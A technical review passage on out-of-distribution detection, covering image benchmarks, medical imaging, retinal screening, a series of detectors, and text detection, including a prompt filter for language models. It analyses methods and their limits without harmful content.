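Whether a system can find the right exposure by itself is less certain. Baek and some of the same colleagues later built a controller called Lens, which picks the exposure that makes the classifier most confident. They tested it on a second data set, ImageNet-ES-Diverse. As *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains, this set uses printed pictures instead of a screen and six lighting conditions instead of two. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, took 20 of its source pictures, printed them again and photographed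 them in four ways. These are mean accuracies over 12 classifiers:

| Set-up | Auto exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES-Diverse, same 20 pictures | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, camera zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, camera zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Lens led by about 20 points on the original set but had no lead in the new set-ups. It also trailed auto exposure, 51% to 63%, on three-dimensional models of a dog, a frog and two cars. The size of the print mattered more than the choice of controller. Yuan and colleagues could not determine why the original captures were so much harder, but they suggest that the camera may have set its exposure for a large white page, leaving the small picture in the middle too dark.

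The study used only twenty pictures and four objects, and it tested no novelty detectors. Still, it suggests that in physical benchmarks, part of what looks like a change in lighting may come from the printing and framing. ImageNet-ES also consists of photographs of reproductions, in this case images on a screen, though Yuan and colleagues did not examine it. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a screen does not reflect light as a solid object would.

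A better controller could still improve accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues chose the best exposure for each picture with hindsight, accuracy was between 79% and 96% in the four printed set-ups. But this method counts a picture as correct if any one of 27 attempts succeeds, so some of those successes must be luck.

Training on more kinds of exposure is another way to reduce the need for refusals. Real captures are expensive, so Kim, Baek and Kim (2026), in *ImageNet-sES*, trained image generators to imitate them. They built one generator for each of the 128 conditions in ImageNet-ES's validation set, using only 200 pictures per condition, and produced 102,400 synthetic captures. Replacing half of a ResNet-50's fine-tuning images with these raised its accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 54.7%, compared with 55.5% using real captures. On ImageNet-ES-Diverse, accuracy rose from 12.3% to 16.0%,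 compared with 17.6% using real captures. Kim and colleagues did not test whether this training changes which images a detector flags.

### Medical images

When a hospital buys a new scanner, every image it takes looks different. The full-spectrum COVID benchmark had too few restyled X-rays to show much about the effect of this change. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) assembled 14 data sets into three larger benchmarks and tested 24 detectors on them.

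| | Tissue slides (MIDOG) | Gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR) | Brain scans (OASIS-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's task | Find dividing cells among lookalikes and other tissue | Name the instrument in view, if any | Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition |
| Restyled | The same cancer on other scanners | Smoke in the picture | Another type of MRI scan, another MRI machine |
| Near-OOD | Other cancers, in people and dogs | Other instruments, including surgical robots | Strokes, tumours, CT scans |
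| Far-OOD | Cervical cells, breast cells from needle samples | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | Hearts, abdomens |

Unlike the full-spectrum benchmarks, OpenMIBOOD scores the restyled images as a separate group and counts flagging them as correct. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that medical training data are often too scarce to make a classifier robust to a new scanner, so it is better for the hospital to know about the change.

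SCALE and ASH, which lead on ImageNet, ranked tenth and twelfth of 24 detectors here on near-OOD images, and energy ranked twenty-second. The table below gives AUROCs. In the last column, the restyled images are the ones the detector should flag.

| Detector | Slides, near | Surgery, near | Brain, near | Near, mean | Restyled, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 88.1% |
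| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 77.0% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% | 63.6% |
| SCALE | 55.7% | 39.0% | 84.3% | 59.7% | 58.0% |
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 40.8% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 40.1% |

These seven detectors rank in the same order in the last two columns. Those that were better at finding near-OOD images also flagged more of the restyled ones, so a hospital that wanted a model to answer on images from a new scanner but refuse on new diseases would gain little by choosing a detector higher in the table.

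The Mahalanobis distance combined over many layers of the network, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, performed best. Gutbrod and colleagues call its results potentially misleading. It almost perfectly separated a canine cancer that came from a different laboratory and scanner, but did much worse on a human cancer from the same laboratory and scanner as the training slides. It also reached 99.2% on slides that differed mainly in the scanner, higher than its score for new cancers. Much of its success therefore seems to come from the early layers' response to appearance. The method also had an advantage because it sets each layer's weight using examples of both familiar and OOD images.

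Confidence scores failed for a different reason. When the surgical classifier predicted "grasper", a common gripping instrument, its mean confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames of robotic instruments absent from its training data. The features of the robotic instruments lay close to those of the grasper, much as the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment looked like trucks. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that few classes and less varied images keep the training features in compact clusters, which would favour distance scores, but they leave the explanation open.

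These results are harder to interpret because some of the near-OOD images do not strictly belong to new classes. A dividing cell in a dog's tumour is still a dividing cell, and a CT scan of a patient with Alzheimer's disease still has a correct label. Gutbrod and colleagues put a data set in the near-OOD group if its context differs enough that they would expect the classifier to be unreliable. By that rule, a different type of MRI scan counts as a restyled image and a CT scan counts as near-OOD, although both can show the same patient's brain.

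The second problem is with the smoke test, where MSP's AUROC was only 32%, meaning that it usually ranked smoky surgical frames as more familiar than clear ones. But the clear test frames all came from one operation that was absent from the classifier's training data, while the smoky ones came from five operations, four of which had supplied that data. The detectors may have responded to differences between operations more than to the smoke. Smoke also often drifted across parts of the picture without an instrument, which had little bearing on the classifier's task.

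### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied clinics in Thailand where nurses took the photographs and typically emailed them in batches to a specialist, who replied within one or two weeks. A deep learning system from Google could give a result on the spot, but its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any photograph below a quality threshold.

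The researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months. MIT Technology Review reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, adds that blur and dark areas could hide the anatomy a result depends on, and that clinicians differ on which photographs are readable.

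Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't miss work. Some nurses believed that the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and some spent time retaking or editing them. The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists first reviewed the rejected photographs alongside the patient's records and referred only those patients who needed it. This made a rejection less of a burden on patients without requiring a change to the system's threshold.

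The system checked image quality, which is different from detecting novelty. A dim photograph of a retina is an example of covariate shift only if someone could still diagnose the eye from it. The published rejection rate does not separate readable photographs from unreadable ones.

American clinics have had similar trouble. The Hospitalist reported on a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist settings. Some of the primary care photographs showed an eyelid or curtains. These percentages count a photograph of a curtain, which is far out of distribution, the same as a slightly dark photograph of a retina.

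Many refused photographs only need to be retaken. In a review of 1,052 patients summarised by the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023), 45% needed drops to widen their pupils before the camera could produce a gradable image. With drops available, 91.7% of the patients got a gradable image. The drops improved the eye photographs in roughly the same way that better exposure improved the pictures in ImageNet-ES.

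Refusals are easy to count because each one leaves a patient without a result. A photograph that the system wrongly accepted looks like any other completed screening unless someone examines it again. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger Thai trial in which regional specialists read every image after the system had. The trial covered 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020, and the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. That figure includes mistakes on accepted images, but it does not show whether unfamiliar images caused them. The trial's refusals are also hard to isolate, because its referral rate of 31.5% combines disease, poor eyesight and ungradable photographs.

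### Refusals that arrive together

Poor light in a clinic affects the images of every patient who comes in that day, so refusals can cluster. Benchmarks that report AUROC and FPR95 don't capture this clustering, because neither metric depends on the order in which images arrive, but it matters a great deal to the people who handle the refusals.

Suppose a hospital's system reads 1,000 scans a day and refuses 5% of them on average. If each refusal has a separate cause, the system refuses about 50 scans on a typical day and very rarely more than 70, so a team that can review 70 a day will almost always keep up. If instead all the refusals come from a scanner fault that makes the system refuse every scan on one day in twenty, the average is still 50 a day, but the team has no scans to review on most days and 1,000 on the day of the fault, when it leaves 930 unread.

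Real systems probably fall in between. The gap between 42.5% and 14.5% in the American study suggests that ungradable photographs cluster by setting, and exposure can have an even stronger effect. With the lamps on in ImageNet-ES, ResNet-50 was 79% accurate on images from the best camera settings and 4.5% accurate on images from the worst. It would be reasonable for a system to refuse nearly every image from a camera fixed on one of the worst settings.

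A shared cause also changes the new classes. Fog, for example, obscures unfamiliar vehicles as well as familiar cars. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* by feeding detectors batches of familiar and new images that all had the same type of severe damage. Detectors that rely on statistics from the training data, such as the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, fell to an AUROC of about 50%. The two groups were still distinguishable from each other, but both had moved away from the training data, so detectors that measure only that distance could no longer separate them. Because these tests deliberately apply the same damage to both groups, they don't show how often a shared cause occurs in practice.

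A burst of refusals gives more information about the cause than a single refusal does. One flagged scan could be the result of a rare disease or a smudged lens. If the system flags every scan after a certain date, the scanner is the more likely cause, and an engineer can check it before a specialist reads a thousand images.

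## Detectors designed to ignore changes of appearance

To accept the sketched dog and refuse the wolf, a detector needs information about which differences matter, and ordinary photographs of dogs and cars don't contain that information. Designers have tried to supply it through an assumption about how style and meaning combine, altered training images, models that have learned from text, and the inputs that arrive after deployment.

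### Subtracting a style score

Yang and colleagues, who built the first full-spectrum benchmarks, also proposed a detector for them called SEM. They treat an image's features x as having a part that carries meaning, xₛ, and a part that carries style, xₙ, and assume that the two vary independently. The probabilities of independent things multiply, so

p(x) = p(xₛ) p(xₙ)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score:

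log p(xₛ) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

A high value means that the image's meaning is familiar. Nobody can observe xₛ directly, but a designer can estimate both terms on the right from the training images. Yang and colleagues estimated p(x) by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the features near the network's output, and p(xₙ) from the means and standard deviations of the first-layer filters. These low-level statistics alone had been almost enough to solve the older digit benchmark.

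Suppose a network has trained on white digits against black, and the true values for three images are as follows:

| Image | Meaning, log p(xₛ) | Style, log p(xₙ) | Overall, log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White 7 on black | −10 | −5 | −15 |
| Black 7 on white | −12 | −40 | −52 |
| White letter A on black | −30 | −6 | −36 |

The letter has a higher overall density than the black 7, so it ranks as more familiar. Subtracting the style column leaves −12 for the black 7 and −30 for the letter, so a detector with a threshold of −20 accepts both digits and refuses the letter.

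In practice the two terms come from different layers, and the later layer may have discarded much of the style. If only a quarter of the style value remains in that layer, log p(x) for the black 7 is −12 − 10 = −22. Subtracting the full −40 gives a score of +18, while the ordinary white 7 gets only about −6. A photograph of gravel with a meaning value of −35 and a style value of −60 would get +10, and the detector would accept it because its style is so unusual. SEM resembles the density ratio that Le Lan and Dinh recommend, but its two densities describe different features, so the style may not cancel.

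SEM outperformed four older detectors on the problem that motivated it. With restyled digits counted as familiar, its AUROC on notMNIST letters was 96.74%, compared with 79.10% for the Mahalanobis distance, the best of the older detectors. At the threshold where it accepted 95% of the familiar images, SEM also accepted 11% of the letters.

Subtracting style explains only part of SEM's lead. On the two near-OOD sets for digits, the density of the output features alone averaged 87.28%, and subtracting style raised that to 88.47%. It raised the average more on the far-OOD sets, from 60.80% to 69.73%. Yang and colleagues also trained the network for ten extra epochs (passes through the training data), partly to make the style statistics of familiar images more compact. Without the extra training, SEM averaged 83.03% on the near-OOD sets. Extra training on classification alone raised this to 86.55%,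 so some of SEM's lead may have come from longer training.

Discarding style also removes a useful clue, since many far-OOD images are easy to detect by their odd appearance. When only ordinary MNIST digits counted as familiar, Yang and colleagues reported a far-OOD average of 94.18% for SEM and over 98% for each of the older detectors. However, SEM's scores on the four individual sets average only about 90%, with the lowest, 77.26%, on textures. On the COVID benchmark, SEM scored 99.51% against CT scans but 52.50% against CIFAR-10, so it could barely distinguish photographs of animals and vehicles from chest X-rays. A CIFAR-10 version of SEM set to accept 95% of familiar images accepted 99.7% of handwritten digits. Subtracting too much, as in the gravel example, would produce failures like these, although the experiments don't isolate it as the cause.

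### Training on altered images

A more direct remedy is to vary the style during training. If the training set also includes black 7s labelled "7", the digit reader can learn that colour does not matter. Data augmentation creates such examples by altering the training images while keeping their labels. The designer supplies the missing information by deciding which alterations leave the meaning unchanged. That decision depends on the task. Random changes of colour would help a digit reader but could stop another system from telling ripe fruit from unripe.

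Zhang and colleagues tested six kinds of augmentation on OpenOOD's full-spectrum version of ImageNet-1K. Among these, AugMix blends several randomly distorted copies of an image, and DeepAugment passes images through networks with randomly altered weights. StyleAugment repaints images in the style of artworks, and PixMix mixes images with patterns such as fractals. The table gives AUROCs for two existing scores, SHE and GradNorm, and the classifier's accuracy on all the familiar images.

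| Training | SHE, near-OOD | SHE, far-OOD | GradNorm, near-OOD | GradNorm, far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.21% | 83.04% | 62.70% | 83.49% | 54.35% |
| AugMix | 69.66% | 83.06% | 67.10% | 81.29% | 57.46% |
| DeepAugment | 68.27% | 78.85% | 65.66% | 76.27% | 57.82% |
| StyleAugment | 66.64% | 82.64% | 65.27% | 81.62% | 55.44% |
| PixMix | 65.02% | 77.03% | 61.07% | 70.00% | 57.27% |

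AugMix with SHE gave the best near-OOD result in the 2023 study, and the network also became more accurate. There was no clear gain on far-OOD images. With GradNorm, every augmentation lowered the far-OOD score, while with MSP most raised it by a point or more. Zhang and colleagues leave the reason open. A network that has learned to tolerate odd-looking images may also respond less to the oddness of textures and other far-OOD pictures.

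They suggest that augmentation helps by steering the network away from patterns that happen to accompany a label but are not part of its meaning. A new object that shares such a pattern would no longer look familiar to the network. This would help even when the test contains no restyled images, and AugMix did raise MSP's near-OOD score by 1.5 points in the standard test, compared with 2.4 points in the full-spectrum test. Most of MSP's gain therefore came from better detection in general rather than greater tolerance of style.

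Augmentation also covers only the changes that someone thought to simulate. For example, training on digital distortions did not prepare a classifier for the badly exposed photos in ImageNet-ES.

### Concepts from language

Models trained on captioned images can cover styles and objects that a single training set lacks. COOkeD therefore adds two CLIP-based classifiers to an ordinary network. One compares the image with the phrase "a photo of a" followed by each class name, and needs no further training. The other is a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features.

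Humblot-Renaux and colleagues average the three sets of class probabilities and use the entropy of the average, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, as the novelty score. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes. If the ordinary network assigns 90% probability to "dog" for an image of a wolf, while the linear classifier assigns 90% to "cat", their average is split about evenly between the two classes, so the disagreement raises the entropy. Averaging the separate confidence values instead would give 90% and hide the disagreement. Averaging confidence values consistently did worst in their comparison.

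On full-spectrum ImageNet-200, COOkeD with a large CLIP model reached an average AUROC of 80.11%, compared with 65.55% for SCALE. On ImageNet-1K, SCALE had a narrow lead. An ensemble of three CLIP models with no ImageNet training scored 74.76% there, almost the same as COOkeD's 75.44%. The ensemble also lost less when the familiar group included restyled images, 8.5 points compared with COOkeD's 13. COOkeD's tolerance of style changes therefore seems to come mostly from CLIP, and training on ordinary ImageNet photographs seems to reduce it.

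This approach assumes that the task resembles something in CLIP's training data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested it on 23 classes of texture, such as "striped", and used other textures as the new classes. CLIP, which matches images to class names, was 56% accurate and detected new textures with an AUROC of 59.63%. A small ordinary network trained on the textures was 79% accurate, with an AUROC of 71.53%. On satellite photographs, CLIP was 70% accurate and the ordinary network was nearly perfect. Combining the classifiers helped in both cases, since the trained ones could make up for CLIP's weakness.

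Language can also describe what an object consists of. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a detector called CoOD that checks an object's parts. The idea is that a sketched bicycle still has wheels, a frame and handlebars in their usual arrangement, while a new object lacks some of the expected parts or combines them differently. CoOD works in four steps:

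1. A language model lists the visible parts of each known class.
2. CLIP locates each part in the image, and CoOD blurs everything else so that the background has less influence.
3. CoOD measures how well each region matches the name of its part, averages the results and multiplies by the probability of the class.
4. It compares the layout of the parts with a small selection of training images, allowing for shifts, rotation and stretching, and adds a weighted score for how well they line up.

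The third step can distinguish a bucket from a basket by the texture of its body. The fourth can detect a cup whose handle is in the wrong place for a basket, even if each part looks familiar on its own.

Liu and colleagues ran an especially demanding test of whether detectors tolerate changes of style. The familiar group contained only restyled or difficult images of 314 ImageNet classes, including artwork and sketches, while the new group contained ordinary photographs of the other 686 classes. A detector that responded mainly to style would score well below 50%. CoOD scored 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for MCM, the version of MSP for CLIP. COOkeD scored 50.8%, although it had reached 69% with a CLIP model of the same size on OpenOOD's easier full-spectrum benchmark.

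A faster version of CoOD that uses the part names but does not locate the parts scored only 68.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from locating the parts and checking their arrangement, and little came from adding the part names. Liu and colleagues credit the arrangement check. This is plausible because a drawing can preserve an object's structure while changing its colours and textures, but they did not test the two steps separately on restyled images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of restyled images, CoOD still accepted 58% of images from new classes.

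Changes of viewpoint are harder for CoOD because it relies on layout. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places. With 104 of its classes as the familiar group, CoOD on plain CLIP scored 93.6%, behind ODIN at 95.1%. For shapeless objects without clear parts, the language model lists few components, and CoOD works much like an ordinary whole-image detector. CoOD is also slow, processing 1.5 images a second on the researchers' computer, compared with 89 for MCM.

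When no validation set is available, Liu and colleagues choose the weight of the layout score using rotated and blurred images as stand-ins for new classes. This is awkward because blurring an image of a dog does not change its class, so the procedure treats a change of appearance as novelty. However, results varied little over the weights they tried.

### Following a drift

Unlike the detectors above, which fix what counts as familiar before deployment, DART keeps updating it during deployment. Lee and colleagues designed DART for batches in which the same damage affects both familiar and new images. It tracks two prototype points in the network's feature space, one for known inputs and one for new ones, and moves both as conditions change. It doesn't change the network's weights or require labels for the incoming images.

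1. In the first batch, DART computes MSP for every image and finds the cut-off that best divides the scores into two clusters. The average features of the confident group become the known prototype, and those of the other group become the new prototype.
2. For each image in the next batch, it measures the distance a to the known prototype and b to the new one. The familiarity score is 1 − a/(a + b), so an image 3 units from the known prototype and 6 from the new one gets 0.67.
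3. It divides these scores into two clusters and ignores any image unusually far from its group's prototype.
4. It averages the remaining features in each group and moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards the new average. It then returns to step 2.

DART does this at several layers and averages their scores, because noise tends to disrupt the later layers more, while some kinds of blur tend to disrupt the earlier ones more.

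Suppose the feature space has two dimensions, with the known prototype at (0, 0) and the new one at (10, 0). Fog then moves every image by 20 in the second direction. A typical known image, now at (0, 20), is 20 from the known prototype and 22.4 from the new one, so it scores 0.53. A typical new image, now at (10, 20), scores 0.47. The known image still correctly scores higher, and the prototypes move toward the shifted images, to (0, 4) and (10, 4).

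A sudden shift along the line between the prototypes can reverse the order of the scores. If the fog instead moves everything by 20 in the first direction, the known image at (20, 0) scores 0.33 and the new one at (30, 0) scores 0.40. DART would then put them in the wrong groups, and later updates would reinforce the mistake. To guard against this, DART uses MSP to re-estimate the known prototype every tenth batch, and swaps the two prototypes if the one for new images is much closer to the estimate. Reversals occurred under some kinds of damage, and the check raised DART's average AUROC on damaged CIFAR-100 images from 74.33% to 77.69%.

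On ImageNet, with severe damage to both familiar and new images, DART averaged an AUROC of 89.05%, compared with 80.01% for ODIN, the next best. When the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images, DART accepted 19% of the new ones and ODIN 59%. On damaged CIFAR-100, OODD, which stores features of recent inputs that look new, had a higher AUROC than DART, at 83.56%. On the damaged version of ImageNet-O, whose images resemble ImageNet's, DART scored only slightly higher than OODD, at 66.63% against 65.83%.

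In the main tests, all the new images in a stream came from one data set, so the second prototype may capture the general look of that data set as well as the novelty of its classes. Lee and colleagues argue that such streams are realistic, since a car may encounter an unfamiliar vehicle but not a medical scan. DART also worked when the new images came from two data sets, with an AUROC above 91% without added damage. With all five data sets mixed, its AUROC fell to 68.08%, perhaps because no single prototype could represent such varied images.

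DART also needs enough known and new images in each batch. The main tests used batches of 100 known and 100 new images, a far higher share of new images than most deployed systems would probably meet. In a test with undamaged images, AUROC stayed above 93% while known images made up between 20% and 80% of each batch, but fell to 70.31% when they made up 90%. Starting with five balanced batches and then updating more slowly restored it to 96.21%, and with 99% known images it was still 89.20%. However, an operator would have to obtain those balanced batches, and the images in them would have to resemble the new classes that turn up later. If a batch contained no new classes, step 3 would still divide it in two.

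The assumption that known and new images undergo the same shift matters even more. When the known images had the most severe damage and the new ones had milder damage, DART's AUROC was between 0.29% and 0.36%, which means it separated the groups almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues suspect that the heavy damage made the classifier less confident about known images than about new ones, so the MSP-based check could not correct the reversal. They consider such a difference in damage unlikely within one environment. It could still arise on a foggy road, where a familiar car in the distance is much harder to see than an unfamiliar vehicle nearby.

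### Identifying the type of shift

Each of these detectors still reduces an image to one number, used only to decide whether to refuse it. An operator may want to retake a blurred photograph, send an image of a new disease to a specialist and retrain the model for a new scanner. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that distinguishing such cases requires more than one score. They trained a simple classifier to identify the source of unfamiliar images from the output of individual detectors. With ImageNet as the familiar data and five other sources, it was right 17% to 23% of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

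They also prove a general limit on what a detector's scores can distinguish. Suppose a detector gives some blurred dogs and some wolves the same score of 7. One collection of images could contain more of those dogs and another more of those wolves, with the same distribution of scores, so nobody could tell the collections apart by the scores alone. The proof constructs such a pair of collections for any score that gives the same value to sufficiently varied inputs, but it does not show that the shifts people care about always form such a pair. The construction also works for several scores used together, unless they distinguish almost every input, so adding scores can reduce the ambiguity without removing it.

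DISC uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from its training images. It adds noise to an image at many strengths, has the model remove the noise each time, and compares the noisy and restored versions. At low noise, the model only has to repair fine detail, while at high noise it has to reconstruct the overall structure. The comparisons cover pixel errors, structure, texture, frequency patterns, and similarity as measured by another network. DISC passes the measurements from every noise level to a classifier as one long list.

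The measurements respond to different changes. In a model trained on butterflies, the structural measure separated flipped and partly blacked-out butterflies from ordinary ones, while the similarity measure changed most sharply for CIFAR images. With ImageNet as the familiar data, DISC identified the source of an unfamiliar image 62% of the time, compared with 34% for a classifier that received the scores of ten older detectors together. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the results were almost the same, at 71.3% for DISC and 70.8% for the older detectors. In that case, keeping several existing scores separate was enough, and it would avoid running a diffusion model at many noise levels.

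These accuracies do not measure how well DISC distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. Jaziri and colleagues treated each data set or type of alteration as its own category. For CIFAR-10, the categories were adversarial images, flipped images, partly blacked-out images, butterflies and handwritten digits. Confusing flipped images with blacked-out ones counts as a mistake, although both are covariate shifts. Some of the new classes also look very different from CIFAR-10 images.

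The classifier also needs labelled examples of every category in advance. A clinic could collect these for known faults, such as a dirty lens or a dark room, and set the system to request another photograph when it detects one. It could not collect examples of a disease nobody has seen, so a classifier with a fixed list of causes would have to assign an image of that disease to one of them.

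## Evidence from text and language models

Text can also change in style while keeping its meaning. Researchers who work on text call this background shift: the genre, register, language or format changes, but a known label is still correct. In a semantic shift, the topic, intent or task is new. Suppose an airline trains a system on formal English requests to book, change or cancel a flight:

| | Like the training data | After the shift |
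|---|---|---|
| Background shift | "I would like to book a flight to Rome on Friday." | "hey can u get me on a plane 2 rome fri" |
| Semantic shift | "I would like to cancel my flight to Rome." | "I would like a meal voucher for my delayed flight to Rome." |

The informal message is still a booking request. The voucher request reads much like the training data, but the system has no label for it.

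### Density and confidence

An early comparison of the two shifts came from Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They tested one detector based on density and one based on confidence. For density, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the familiar texts and measured its perplexity on new ones:

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

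Here T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and perplexity is high when the model predicts each next token badly. The confidence score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest probability that a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier assigns to any class.

They expected the two scores to respond to different shifts. Their argument assumes, as the SEM detector for images later did, that semantic features s and background features b vary independently, so density depends on both. If the background also has nothing to do with the label, it drops out of the label probabilities:

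p(y|x) ∝ p(s|y) p(y)

An ideal classifier would be equally confident about the formal booking request and the informal one.

Arora and colleagues used 14 pairs of data sets. For semantic shift, they held back some classes of news stories and Wikipedia articles. For background shift, they kept the task and changed the source, for example from film reviews to reviews of businesses. These are some of the AUROCs:

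| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Shift | Density | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes of news | 36 other classes | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| Four classes of Wikipedia article | Ten other classes | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Short film reviews | Longer film reviews | Background | 97.9% | 66.2% |
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 77.9% | 67.1% |

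Confidence did better on both semantic pairs, and density did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs. But detecting a background shift is not always useful. The classifier trained on short film reviews correctly labelled 93.8% of those reviews and 94.4% of the business reviews. A system that refused inputs based on density would reject most of the business reviews without improving accuracy. Arora and colleagues suggest that when a shift is mainly in background, it may be better to adapt the classifier than to detect the shift.

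Both detectors struggled on "challenge" data, which researchers design to expose a model's shortcuts. On film reviews that people had edited just enough to reverse the opinion, density scored 53.5% and confidence 63.7%. Another test used pairs of sentences, where the classifier determines whether the second follows from the first. Adding "and true is true" five times to the first sentence lowered density's score to 19.6%, because language models give high probability to repetition. Confidence scored 51.6% on the same pairs. Density scored only 4.5% on pairs that were built around antonyms and also repeated most of their words.

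Arora and colleagues class the edited reviews and the antonym pairs as semantic shifts, but neither contains a new class. An edited review is still positive or negative, and only the words that indicate the opinion have changed. A detector that accepts it is correct by the definition used for images, although the classifier may well mislabel it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, added distance scores to the comparison. Before fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa's features averaged 93.3% on background shifts and 74.2% on semantic ones. After fine-tuning, it averaged 72.3% and 88.5%. Fine-tuning seems to discard information that does not help with the task, such as text length. The longer film reviews average 230 tokens and the short ones 19, so length makes them easy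 to tell apart. As fine-tuning went on, sentence length became harder to recover from the features, and the AUROC for detecting the longer reviews fell.

Chen and colleagues treat the lower score on background shifts as a problem, and they combine both sets of features in a detector meant to flag either shift. The fine-tuned features are the better choice for a system that should keep answering when only the style changes. Even with these features, though, an AUROC of 72% means that restyled text usually ranks as less familiar than text in the original style.

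### Accepting only typical prompts

Many safety filters for language models learn from examples of harmful requests. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, propose a filter, T3, that learns only from acceptable prompts and flags any prompt that is unlike them. In the main tests, its reference set contains about 40,000 prompts, mostly instructions and questions that people wrote for AI assistants. T3 works in four steps:

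1. Three embedding models each turn the prompt into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. Around every reference prompt, T3 draws a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball, and inside how many.
3. Around the new prompt, it draws a ball that reaches the k-th nearest of the other new prompts. It records whether this ball contains any reference prompts, and what share of them.
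4. These four measurements from three models give twelve numbers. T3 flags the prompt if the numbers are unusual for acceptable prompts, according to either a mixture of bell curves or a learned boundary called a one-class SVM.

The table compares the one-class SVM version with DuoGuard, a filter trained to recognise harm. The figures are AUROCs.

| Harmful test set | T3 | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|
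| OffensEval (social media posts) | 99.4% | 82.7% |
| HatEval (Twitter posts) | 99.0% | 78.9% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 95.8% | 82.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful instructions) | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| XSTest (short questions) | 58.0% | 84.2% |

T3 does best where the harmful text is in a different genre from the reference prompts. Tweets don't look like instructions to an assistant, whether or not they are hateful, so background shift could explain much of T3's success on the first two sets. The questions in the last two sets are phrased more like ordinary prompts, and T3 falls well behind DuoGuard on them. The other version of T3 does better on these two sets, at 72.8% and 67.9%, but still trails DuoGuard.

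Much of T3's performance comes from its third step, which compares a prompt with others that arrive at the same time. In a separate comparison on four test sets, FPR95 was at most 1.6% with all the measurements and between 21% and 35% without those from step 3. Each test drew its harmful prompts from a single benchmark, so they probably resembled one another more than harmful prompts in real traffic would.

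Ganguly and colleagues' FPR95 appears to be the share of harmful prompts accepted when the filter accepts 95% of safe ones, although they describe it as the share of safe prompts refused when the filter catches 95% of harmful ones. On OR-Bench, a test of wrongly refused prompts, T3's best figure is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe prompts. If this reading is right, the large reductions in "false positives" that the paper reports are reductions in harmful prompts missed.

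T3 has little basis for distinguishing harmful text from acceptable text when the two overlap. One test treated assistant responses that people had preferred as acceptable and those they had rejected as harmful. The preferred responses also contained a lot of profanity, and every method scored about 50%. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable in general under this kind of overlap.

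### Harmless prompts in unfamiliar styles

A filter of this kind is most likely to raise a false alarm on a harmless prompt written in an unusual way. Ganguly and colleagues' tests do not measure this:

- **Other languages.** T3's AUROC stayed between 97.7% and 98.2% across 14 languages on one benchmark. But the test sets contained only harmful prompts, and the safe prompts came from the collection that had supplied the reference set. A filter that flagged everything in an unfamiliar language would also have done well.
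- **Specialised subjects.** T3 scored above 99% on harmful prompts about code and human resources, with no harmless prompts from the same sources for comparison.
- **Alarming but harmless prompts.** On OR-Bench, T3 had an AUROC of 93.4%, against 93.1% for DuoGuard. For this test, the researchers used 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts as the reference set, so such prompts were no longer unfamiliar.
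- **Odd phrasing.** On a benchmark called WildGuardMix, they counted every prompt with an adversarial style as harmful, even if the request itself was harmless. Flagging such a prompt raised T3's score.

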